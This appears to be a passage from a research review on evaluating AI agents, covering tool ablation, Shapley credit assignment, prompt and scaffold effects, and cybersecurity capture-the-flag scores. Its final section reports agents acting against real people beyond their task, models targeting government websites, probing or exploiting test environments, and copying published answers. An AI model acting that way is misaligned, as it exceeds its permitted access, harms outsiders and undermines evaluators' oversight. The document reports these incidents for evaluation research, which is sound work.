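| Python only | 56% |
| Both | 60% |

Removing both bash and Python lowers the score by 55 points, while removing only bash lowers it by four and removing only Python lowers it by three. Adding the two separate effects gives seven points, which greatly understates how much the tools contribute together.

Removing tools one at a time can also overstate their combined contribution. If an agent needs two tools together to succeed, removing either one reduces its score to zero, so the two losses add up to twice its original score.

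In the joint institute test, Seah and colleagues report one condition without the shell tools and another without the Python tool, but none without both. That fourth condition would have taken 1,190 more attempts per model. It would have shown to what extent scores fell only slightly because each tool could stand in for the other.

### Testing every combination

A full factorial design tests every combination of parts. With k parts, each either present or absent, there are 2^k combinations, so two tools need the four conditions in the table.

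The main effect of a part is the average change it makes across all combinations of the others. Bash adds 52 points when the agent lacks Python and 4 when the agent has Python, so its main effect is 28. The interaction is the difference between those two changes, 4 − 52 = −48 (some textbooks halve it). A negative interaction means the parts overlap, and a positive one means each makes the other more useful.

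Another way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it shares out a team's winnings among its members. The analyst imagines adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in score when a given part arrives. For part i out of n parts:

```
φ_i = Σ_S  [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]
```

The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, including the empty set. |S| is the number of parts in S, and v is the agent's score with the parts shown. With two tools there are only two orders:

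```
bash added first:    57 − 5  = 52
bash added second:   60 − 56 =  4
φ_bash   = (52 + 4) / 2 = 28

φ_Python = (51 + 3) / 2 = 27
```

The two values add up to 55, the whole gain from having both tools. Shapley values always add up to the whole gain, which is their main attraction. With two parts they equal the main effects, but with more they usually differ, because the Shapley value gives extra weight to cases where a part is added first or last.

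A part's Shapley value does not predict how much the score will fall when someone removes that part. Bash gets 28 points of credit here, but removing it from the full agent lowers the score by only four. An evaluator deciding whether to drop bash needs the four-point figure, while one who wants to know how much the agent depends on running code at all needs the 55-point drop from losing every tool that runs code.

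### Five components, 32 combinations

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested every combination of five scaffold components: tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component is a short block of instructions in the prompt. The tool-use block describes commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer. The planning block tells the model to plan before each action, and the reflection block tells it to assess each result.

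Liu used 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, HotpotQA and GSM8K. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article, and GSM8K questions are school mathematics problems. HotpotQA answers receive an F1 score from 0 to 1, which measures how much their words overlap with those of the correct answer.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, tool use had a Shapley value of +0.177 on HotpotQA, about 70% of the sum of the five absolute values. Planning had a value of −0.029, with a 95% interval from −0.055 to −0.003. The table compares the Shapley values with two simpler measures calculated from Liu's scores for individual combinations.

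| Component | Change when added to tool use alone | Loss when removed from the full set | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | – | 0.18 | +0.18 |
| Structured reasoning | −0.07 | 0.07 | +0.03 |
| Reflection | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Memory | −0.10 | −0.04 (a gain) | −0.02 |
| Planning | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

Structured reasoning looks useful when evaluators remove it from the full set, but harmful when they add it to an agent that has only tools. Planning lowers the score on average, but looks harmless when it is removed last.

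Some of this is noise, because these figures come from a single run of each combination. Liu repeated several combinations ten times, and tool use alone averaged 0.233, down from 0.284 in the single run. The apparent harm from adding structured reasoning to it shrank from 0.07 to 0.02, which could easily be chance. Of the four other components, only reflection clearly lowered the score when Liu added it to tool use alone. The lead of tool use is much more reliable, since using the ten-run averages wherever Liu gives them lowers its Shapley value only to about 0.16.

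Over the ten runs, the agent with tools alone also outscored the agent with all five components, by 0.233 to 0.177, and did better in eight of the ten. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. (The five-component agent's score and the Shapley value of tool use are both 0.177 by coincidence.)

Liu also fitted a regression in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount. It explains 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores, and Liu concludes that developers can assess each component independently. But tool access alone explains about 86%, so the good fit is weak evidence of how the other four components combine.

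On GSM8K, the same model scored 22% with tools alone, 33% with tools and reflection, 43% with tools, reflection and structured reasoning, and 24% with all five components. Liu warns that a developer who adds components one at a time would stop at tools alone, because adding any one other component lowers the score. These figures contradict that warning, since adding reflection and then structured reasoning raises the score both times and leads to the best combination.

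Extra components reduced performance less in stronger models. On HotpotQA, the best combination of components beat the full set by 32% for Llama 3.1 8B, 19% for Llama 3.1 70B and less than 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. For the 70B model, the best combination was tools with reflection, and tools alone did no better than the full set.

Liu found a smaller combination that matched or beat the full set in every setting, but chance could explain this. If all 16 combinations with tools were equally good, random variation would put the full set on top only one time in 16. The 19% gap for the 70B model comes from a single run and is not statistically significant.

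The +0.177 credited to tool use combines the benefit of searching with the benefit of being able to submit an answer. The submission command is part of the tool-use block, so an agent without the block also lacks the proper way to answer. Liu acknowledges that this partly explains the very low scores without tools. A better design would give every agent the submission command, as most CTF experiments do.

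The agents answered short questions in at most four steps of up to 256 tokens each. Most of the models were small, and none of the tasks resembled hours of work in a shell. These effects would probably differ in size for bash in a cybersecurity test, and planning or memory could help much more on longer tasks.

### Changing the prompt and keeping the tools

A simpler way to separate the effects of prompts and tools is to keep the tools fixed and rewrite the prompt. The institutes did this in the joint test with two new prompts. One asked for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting, and the other asked for step-by-step reasoning and included an example. The runs with the original prompt and both new ones all used a temperature of 1.0.

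| Prompt | Model E, InterCode | Model E, Cybench | Model F, InterCode | Model F, Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.5% | 10.5% | 56.5% | 8.2% |
| Chain of thought | 62.0% | 9.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Step by step, with an example | 62.8% | 10.0% | 50.8% | 7.7% |

The original prompt scored highest in every column. If the prompts made no difference, that would happen about one time in 54, so the new prompts probably lowered scores somewhat on these tasks. They also made Model E's successful runs longer, with an average of 19 messages under either new prompt and 16 under the original. Model F's successful runs averaged 10 or 11 messages with all three prompts.

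The HiBayES analysis found no significant effect of the prompt, but it estimated a single effect for both models, as it did for the tools. The chain-of-thought prompt lowered Model E's InterCode score by 5.5 points and Model F's by only 0.9.

Rewording the prompt can change a score by five or six points even when the tools stay the same, which is enough to hide a modest tool effect or be mistaken for one. The institutes never tested a new prompt with a tool removed, so their results can't show whether a different prompt would have helped the agents cope without bash or Python.

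Merves and colleagues found in the Kali study that extra advice often lowered scores, but another security experiment gives weak evidence for the opposite. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 180 attempts at CTF challenges by an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent always had the same security tools, including a network scanner and a debugger, but its written guidance ranged from bare tool definitions to a large collection of lessons and attack templates. It attempted each of 15 challenges three times with each version of the guidance.

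| Documentation | Length in tokens | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) |
| Lessons from earlier attempts | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) |
| Attack templates | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) |
| Everything | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) |

The success rate rose at every step, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.71). The 95% interval for the gain from full documentation runs from −6.8 to +24.6 percentage points, so the documents may have helped a great deal and the title is too strong. Reliably detecting a true gain of nine points would take roughly 285 independent attempts per condition, more than six times as many as the agent made.

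Chacko and colleagues suggest that written guidance matters less when tools return quick, well-structured feedback, because the agent can correct its mistakes as it goes. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the feedback. They also recognise that an agent that already succeeds 78% of the time has little room to improve.

More text can also make the agent perform worse. On a task that required inferring a secret from a program's response times, the agent succeeded in two of three attempts with the templates and one of three with all the text, though a difference of one attempt is weak evidence. From the logs, the additional lessons appear to have led the agent towards an unsuitable technique.

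When a longer prompt changes a score, either its content or its length could be responsible. To separate the two, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, gave agents on simulated customer-service tasks either a plan written for the task or a sham plan with the same number of words, drawn from the company's policy and randomly shuffled. Across four models, the real plans raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points over the sham plans, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. Agents given sham plans scored 1.9 points higher than agents given no added text, a difference that could be due to chance.

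The benefit varied between models, from about 13 points for DeepSeek Flash and Qwen to slightly below zero for Kimi. It was also larger on the more complex tasks (13 points) than on the simpler ones (two points). It is unclear what information went into the plans, so they may have given away more than an ordinary planning step could.

This result does not contradict Liu's finding that planning hurt. Liu told the model to make plans, while Zhang and colleagues supplied finished ones.

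Liu also tested prompts with meaningless padding and concluded that prompt length did not explain the harm from extra components. But the padded prompts scored about 0.03, close to the bare model's 0.05, so the agent presumably had no tools in that test. A fairer test would have added the padding to an agent with its tools.

### Crossing models with scaffolds

To separate the model from the software around it, researchers run several models in each of several scaffolds. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, sets out the arithmetic clearly:

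- **Model effect:** the model's average score across all scaffolds, minus the overall average.
- **Scaffold effect:** the scaffold's average score across all models, minus the overall average.
- **Interaction:** how far the score of a particular pair differs from what those two effects predict.
- **Run-to-run variation:** how far a single run differs from the average for its pair.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran each of three models in both of two scaffolds, on tasks from eight scientific fields. In the ReAct scaffold, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as one stream of text, while in the other it makes structured calls through the provider's interface. The researchers attribute 41.4% of the explained variation in success to the models' reasoning ability, 30.1% to the field and scope of the task,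 and 1.5% to the scaffold.

The small scaffold share does not mean that tools matter little, because both scaffolds offered exactly the same tools. It mainly measures the format of the calls. The statistical model also had no term for an interaction between model and scaffold, and the published scores suggest a large one. These are simple averages over the 17 combinations of field and difficulty that the paper lists:

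| Model | ReAct | Structured calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

Changing the scaffold barely affected two of the models but multiplied GPT-OSS-120B's score by about nine. On a task to build a model of a molecule on a surface, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 0% to 100%. Under the *MedicalHarness* definitions, the model accounts for 77% of the variation in these six averages, the scaffold for 5%, and the interaction between the two for 18%. An analysis with no interaction term therefore leaves out most of the scaffold's influence.

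The likely cause is formatting. Ríos-García and colleagues found malformed output in 41% of the GPT-OSS-120B records and 0.5% of Claude's, and they did not repair it. An evaluator who tried only ReAct would have concluded that GPT-OSS-120B could hardly do any of this work.

Public leaderboards cover far more agents, but developers usually submit a model in only one scaffold. If that scaffold runs no other model, the data can't separate the model's effect on the score from the scaffold's. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) has a similar problem because most scaffolds in its data appear in only one benchmark.

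In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in open-source software. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared in only one scaffold, so Bulut repeated the analysis on a core of 35 submissions in which every model had run in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models.

| Share of the variation in agents' ability | Model | Scaffold | Particular pair |
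|---|---|---|---|
| All 166 submissions | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| The 35 that cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all submissions | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The core gives the better estimate for SWE-bench, but it is imprecise, with an interval of 2% to 39% for the scaffold's share. The result is similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The share for the model-scaffold pair includes run-to-run noise as well as the interaction, but some of the interactions look substantial. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with one company's agent, while GPT-4o got one of its worst, 26%, with the same agent. GPT-4o reached 38% or 39% in two other scaffolds.

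Even a 14% share can mean a large difference in success rates. In Bulut's core, the standard deviation between scaffolds is about 0.92 on the logit scale, so a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise a 50% success rate to about 72%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

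The scaffold's share looks small partly because the models differ so much. If the models in the core were half as spread out and nothing else changed, the scaffold's share would rise from 14% to about 35%. Scaffolds will therefore look more important in a comparison of closely matched models than in a comparison of old and new ones.

The share also depends on what else the total includes. Ríos-García and colleagues assign 1.5% to the scaffold, but their total includes differences between tasks, while Bulut divided up only the differences between agents.

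*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for open-weight models, the choice of scaffold affected cost more than accuracy on a set of coding tasks.

In small crossed experiments, noise can also look like a scaffold effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, and one model's score varied by up to 27 percentage points between scaffolds. But when the researchers reran one combination unchanged, with the temperature still at zero, its score rose from 73% to 87%. That rise is half the largest apparent scaffold effect.

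### The cost, and the choice of parts

The number of combinations to test doubles with each added part. The agents in the joint test had five callable tools, which makes 32 combinations, and ten tools would make 1,024. At 1,190 attempts per combination, a full factorial test of the five tools would take 38,080 attempts per model. Testing two versions of the prompt or two temperatures would double the total again.

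*AgentSHAP* (2025), a method for measuring the importance of individual tools, estimates Shapley values from a random sample of tool combinations instead of testing them all. With many tools, sampling requires far fewer tests, but it adds to the uncertainty already caused by variation in the agents' results. An evaluator who only wants to know whether bash and Python can replace each other can test the four combinations of those two tools and keep everything else fixed.

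A tool's Shapley value depends on how the researcher divides the agent into parts, and more computing power would not change that. Suppose an agent needs only one of several tools to run code, and running code adds 55 points to its score. With two such tools, each has a Shapley value of 27.5. Adding a third lowers the value of each to 18.3, although the first two work as before. If the researcher instead treats all three as one part called "code execution", that part gets the full 55.

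The choice of tasks affects the credit just as much. In Liu's experiment, reflection had a Shapley value of almost zero on HotpotQA and +0.065 on GSM8K, with the same model and the same five components. A benchmark that mixed the two would give a value in between, and changing the mix would change reflection's credit even if the agent stayed the same.

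## What does a score without a tool say about capability?

A score measures performance, meaning how often an agent succeeded with particular tools, prompts and limits. Capability is what the model could do under the conditions that suit it best, and the two can differ widely. In the *AlphaDiana* experiment, Kimi-K2.6 succeeded in 86.7% of its attempts at a mathematics competition with OpenCode's tools and in 96.7% without them. The model could have ignored the tools, so the lower score understates what it could achieve with them available.

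Let A stand for the tools an evaluator allows, and s for every other choice, including the prompt, the token limit and which of the allowed tools to list:

```
P(A, s) = the success rate with tools A and settings s
C(A)    = the highest P(A, s) that any settings can produce
```

Elicitation is the search for settings that bring P up to C. Allowing another tool can lower P, as the calculator did for GPT-4.1-mini, but it cannot lower C, because the best settings could leave that tool out.

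A removal experiment measures the change in performance (P), but evaluators often want to know the change in capability (C). Suppose an evaluator tunes a prompt for an agent with bash and gets 60%, then removes bash, keeps the prompt and gets 50%. A new prompt, written for the remaining tools, might raise the score to 57%. Removing bash then lowers performance by ten points but capability by perhaps only three. The joint institute test probably overstates the loss of capability because its prompt still listed the missing tool.

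### Why developers call scores lower bounds

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that an agent that completes a task has shown it can do at least that much. A failure is much weaker evidence that the agent lacks the capability, because a different prompt or tool might have led to success. The paper adds that successes support predictions about similar tasks from the same set, but it is unclear how far they generalize to other settings.

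OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) applies this reasoning to capture-the-flag tasks. The two models, which anyone can download, had a Linux machine with common security tools installed. OpenAI writes that the results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability" because more scaffolding or better elicitation could raise them substantially.

OpenAI's method of counting successes already brings the score closer to capability. It runs each task 16 times and reports pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds once in 16 runs, a random 12 of those runs include the success 75% of the time. If it succeeds twice, a random 12 include at least one success 95% of the time.

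OpenAI also trained a version of the larger model on cybersecurity challenges to find out what an attacker could achieve by modifying it. On professional-level tasks, this version came within three percentage points of OpenAI's o3. Whether such training counts as elicitation is debatable. OpenAI says its training method adds new capabilities. If so, the result is a lower bound on the capability of a modified model, not of the released one. But anyone who downloads the model can modify it, so the modified version is the one that matters for misuse.

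We can't infer the limit of a model's ability from a lower bound of zero. OpenAI tested its models on five simulated networks, and no model completed a scenario, even with hints. To conclude that the models couldn't complete one, an evaluator would need evidence that better elicitation wouldn't help, such as repeated serious attempts to improve the agent that all failed.

A score is not always a lower bound on capability, either. An agent that copies a published answer gets credit for a skill it never used. Luck can also raise a score, especially if an evaluator tries many settings and reports the best result. For example, suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks with any prompt, and an evaluator tries ten prompts once each. The best of the ten scores will be about 62% on average. Rerunning the best prompt and reporting only the new score would remove this bias.

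The gpt-oss results also show how much a score without tools depends on the other settings. OpenAI tested both models with and without tools at three levels of reasoning effort. AIME is a mathematics competition. Codeforces is a programming contest site, and the tool in that test was a terminal. Each cell gives the score without tools first.

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
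| AIME 2025, larger model | 50.4% → 72.9% | 80.0% → 91.6% | 92.5% → 97.9% |
| AIME 2025, smaller model | 37.1% → 57.5% | 72.1% → 90.4% | 91.7% → 98.7% |
| Codeforces rating, larger model | 1595 → 1653 | 2205 → 2365 | 2463 → 2622 |
| Codeforces rating, smaller model | 1366 → 1251 | 1998 → 2064 | 2230 → 2516 |

On AIME, both models did far better at high effort without tools than at low effort with them. An evaluator who saw only the low-effort scores without tools would greatly underestimate their mathematical ability. On Codeforces, access to a terminal lowered the smaller model's rating by 115 points at low effort and raised it by 286 at high effort. Under the standard Elo formula, a lead of 286 points means winning about 84% of the time.

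OpenAI also warns that the gpt-oss models need a particular message format to perform at their best. A format mismatch may partly explain why, in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B did much worse in the ReAct scaffold than with structured calls.

### When the restricted score is the right one

A bank that runs an agent without a shell needs to know how the agent performs without one. The score with a shell doesn't measure that, even though it comes closer to the model's full capability.

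UK AISI drew the same distinction when it explained its own cybersecurity tests. To assess the models' maximum capability, it allowed internet access and had the model providers' cyber classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) switched off. It acknowledged that the public doesn't get the models in that form.

But the restricted score is only relevant if the restriction holds in use. In the joint test, agents without the Python tool ran Python from bash, so a company that removed the same tool from its own agent would have gained almost no protection. Whoever downloads an open-weight model such as gpt-oss chooses its tools. Even when a company hosts the model, a user can often copy a script the model writes and run it elsewhere.

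Restricted systems need elicitation too. To learn how well the agent will serve its customers, the bank should test it with the prompt and limits it plans to use. To learn how much harm a hostile user could cause, it needs the highest score that any prompt can produce with the remaining tools, which is C(A) for the restricted set. The average score with an ordinary prompt would understate that harm.

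### Comparing which problems an agent solves

Two agents can have the same score and solve different problems. If an agent solves 60 of 100 problems with a tool and 60 without it, the tool may have added nothing, or it may have made 30 new problems solvable while causing 30 failures. Guo and colleagues therefore compared the sets of problems that DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, their two image-reasoning agents, solved in three settings:

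- **With tools:** the agent as its developers released it, able to write and run code.
- **Without tools:** the same agent, with a prompt that forbade code.
- **Text-only reasoner:** a separate model that could see the images but had never learned to call a tool. Its training data came from the same source as DeepEyesV2's.

If T, F and R are the sets of problems solved in these three settings, the overlap is:

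```
overlap = |T ∩ (F ∪ R)| / |T|
```

Of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, it also solved 93.2% in at least one of the other two settings. For Thyme, the share was 96.0%. The questions covered photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics. DeepEyesV2 also generated more tokens with tools, averaging 445 per question compared with 413 without them.

Some of the remaining 4% to 7% may be noise. Suppose an agent always solves 60 of 100 problems, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the rest. It solves about 70 in one run, and a second run with the same setup solves about 65 of those 70, an overlap of about 93%. The overlap between two runs with the tools is therefore the natural baseline.

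The measure can also hide a tool's benefit. If a tool raises the success rate on a problem from 20% to 90%, at least one of two attempts without it will still succeed 36% of the time. In those cases, the problem counts as solvable without the tool, even though the tool makes the agent far more reliable.

A bigger weakness is that the overlap includes questions on which the agent never called its tool. On the same test sets, DeepEyesV2 called its tool on 28,144 questions and Thyme on only 804. Thyme used its tool on fewer than 3% of the questions, so its 96.0% overlap mostly reflects questions it answered without the tool.

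Guo and colleagues also report more informative results that cover only the questions on which an agent called its tool. For these questions, they compare the agent with the same agent without tools and leave out the text-only reasoner.

| Result | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme | Thyme, mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% | 31.7% |
| Wrong both with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% | 43.1% |
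| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% | 22.0% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% | 3.3% |

The tools corrected about as many of DeepEyesV2's answers as they made wrong. The overlap on these questions is 52.3 / (52.3 + 9.3), or 85%, noticeably lower than the headline figure.

Thyme's mathematics results are quite different. It called its tool on 123 of these questions, and got 27 right only with tools and four right only without them. Chance is very unlikely to produce a split that uneven. So the tool often helped when Thyme chose to use it for mathematics, but these cases barely affect the overall figure. The prompt that forbade code may have caused some of the failures without tools, because it put the agent in a situation it hadn't trained for.

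The high overlap probably doesn't carry over to security tasks. An image agent without tools can still see the picture, but a security agent without tools can't contact a server, test an exploit or do exact arithmetic on numbers with hundreds of digits. In the Delft experiment, agents solved nine cryptography tasks at least once with Python's standard library, and at most two of those by reasoning alone, an overlap of no more than 22%. However, Iordache favoured tasks where tools were likely to help.

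The method would suit security tests. In the joint test, each agent attempted every task ten times with all its tools (the baseline) and ten times without bash. An evaluator could list the tasks each agent solved only with bash, then compare two halves of the baseline attempts to estimate how many tasks would appear on the list by chance. Seah and colleagues published a task-by-task grid for the InterCode baseline but only summary results for the runs without a tool.

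### Faults and limits that look like inability

An agent can also fail because its environment is broken. Seah and colleagues searched the baseline InterCode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout", and found signs of a fault in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.

These faults could explain most of the gap between the two models. The table applies the two percentages to the success rates at a temperature of 1.0, but the transcripts came from runs at 0.7, so the results are approximate.

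| InterCode success rate | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Leaving out the flagged failures | about 70% | about 68% |
| Counting the flagged failures as successes | about 72% | about 74% |

Leaving out the flagged failures shrinks the gap from 11 points to about two. Counting them all as successes puts Model F ahead, but that is an extreme assumption, since many of those attempts might have failed anyway.

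A keyword search is a crude way to find faults, because "timeout" can mean that a service was down or that the agent started a calculation that would never finish. The institutes also had a language model scan the baseline transcripts, and it found broadly similar problems for both agents. This casts doubt on the threefold difference between the models, some of which may reflect how the agents behaved after something went wrong.

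Some of the faults were real, however. Both agents failed InterCode task 7 on all ten attempts. The transcript shows an agent failing to download a file because the machine couldn't find the website's address, although the institutes could open the file in an ordinary browser. The instructions for task 79 named a file `encrypt.txt` instead of `encrypt.py`, and the institutes say this mistake directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail. This case is less clear-cut because the transcript also shows a directory listing with the right name, so a more careful agent could have recovered. Seah and colleagues say that stronger models probably would have solved most of the affected tasks.

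Faults also distort the measured effect of removing a tool. If a task is impossible with or without bash, removing bash can't change the result. Suppose faults block 20 of the 79 tasks and removing bash lowers an agent's score on the rest by ten points. The overall score then falls by about 7.5 points. A fault can also exaggerate the effect if the missing tool was the agent's only way to work around the fault.

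Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, and Model F in 19%. Seah and colleagues doubled the token limit to 5 million and found almost no additional successes, although they have no results for Model F on Cybench at the higher limit. So Model E seems to have run out of tokens because it was stuck.

This check applies only to agents with all their tools. The institutes changed one setting at a time, so they never tested the higher limit with a tool missing. This gap matters because agents used more tokens when either tool was missing. Some attempts may have been close to success when they reached the limit, in which case the limit caused part of the drop.

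The existing records could partly show whether the token limit lowered the score without bash. For the baseline runs, the institutes estimated the score under a smaller token budget by counting only the successes that fit within it. Most of the gains came before 1 million tokens. If the same calculation for the runs without bash showed successes still accumulating close to the 2.5 million limit, the limit probably lowered the score, but it probably didn't if the successes stopped early.

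Giving up can also look like inability. With the original prompt, Model F gave up on about 40% of its failed attempts. The chain-of-thought prompt reduced this to 30–33%, but the model's InterCode score still fell slightly. Greater persistence alone apparently didn't help it solve more tasks.

Even the models' different responses to temperature may come from their settings rather than the models themselves. Model F's settings always excluded the least likely words from its output, while Model E's didn't. High temperatures make unlikely words more common, so Model F's settings may have protected it from this effect. Seah and colleagues suggest this explanation and recommend testing the settings separately.

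### Would the strongest models respond in the same way?

Seah and colleagues caution that results from two openly released models may not apply to other model families or to larger, closed models. Neither of their agents solved much of Cybench, while several models in 2026 solve nearly all of it.

One reason to expect similar results is that the tools overlap regardless of the model. Bash can start Python for any agent, and a stronger model should discover this more easily. The coding experiment in *What Does a Harness Buy?* also suggests this, since Claude Opus 5 did about equally well when it lost either its shell or its file-editing tools. Stronger models should also waste fewer steps. Model F often called tools that had never existed, and Model E repeated failed calls, so some of their difficulties may have had little to do with the missing tool.

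On the other hand, stronger models can lose more points when a tool is removed. An agent that solves 10% of Cybench can lose at most ten points, and it never reaches the later stages of a hard task, where a particular tool might be essential. In the gpt-oss results, the terminal raised Codeforces scores more when the models reasoned at medium or high effort than at low effort. Anthropic's strongest models also gained around 50 points from tools when reading specialised charts, so greater ability evidently doesn't make tools unnecessary on every kind of task.

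The size of a drop is also a poor guide by itself. Suppose removing a tool shifts every model by −0.3 on the logit scale:

```
starting at 10.5%:  falls to  8.0%   (2.5 points)
starting at 50.0%:  falls to 42.6%   (7.4 points)
starting at 94.1%:  falls to 92.2%   (1.9 points)
```

The weakest and strongest models both appear almost unaffected by losing the tool, although it matters equally to all three models. If the institutes' joint test on Cybench were repeated with a model that solves 94% of the tasks, the tasks would therefore be too easy to show the tool's effect, which is the opposite of the problem the institutes had. The repeat would need harder tasks that the model solves about half the time.

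Agents look for another route when they lose a tool, and this is probably the most transferable finding. The slight decline in success rates is much less likely to transfer, because it depends on these two models, their errors and their starting scores. Seah and colleagues warn that a token limit that made no difference to their agents could hold back a more capable one, which may make real progress late in a long attempt.

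### The internet restrictions of 2026

In 2026, evaluators began to restrict the strongest models' internet access for reasons unrelated to measurement. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people, outside the task they had been given. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that it could resume most of its evaluation work after tightening its controls on internet access, adding real-time monitoring and changing how it designs evaluations.

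According to Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026), Anthropic restricted internet access for its internal evaluations in October after its models took unintended actions, including targeting government websites.

In practice, both changes remove tools. OpenAI, whose models the institute was testing, explains that the institute had enabled internet access so that agents could find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. An agent without a connection can't download a missing program or look up how to use one. If evaluators don't install replacements in advance, scores could fall even though the models are just as capable.

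Scores could also fall because agents can no longer copy published solutions, as some did in the *CTFusion* experiments. Giving agents an offline copy of the usual software packages could separate the two causes, because it would restore the tools but not the published answers.

It is unclear whether either organisation has published scores from before and after its restrictions. A simple comparison of scores from, say, July and November would be hard to interpret anyway, because the models and the monitoring also changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such change, a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Evaluators should report these attempts separately, because if they count them as failures, the score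 partly measures how often the classifier ends tasks.

Many agents that companies and the public use can search the web, so a test without an internet connection may underestimate both the model's maximum capability and its performance in everyday products. It is still the right test for a system that will run offline.

Some earlier tests meant to run without internet access may have had it. OpenAI reports that Irregular, the testing company, meant to isolate a set of capture-the-flag evaluations from the internet, but a configuration error let the models reach it. Anthropic also found that models had made use of errors in its own test environments, though none of these errors led to a compromise of outside systems. Evaluators comparing scores with and without the internet need to check the network records to confirm what access the agent had.

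Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI's frontier models will no longer have internet access while they train. This could have a more lasting effect than a restriction during testing. A model that never practises on the live internet may be worse at using it, and reconnecting it for a test wouldn't be enough to correct that.
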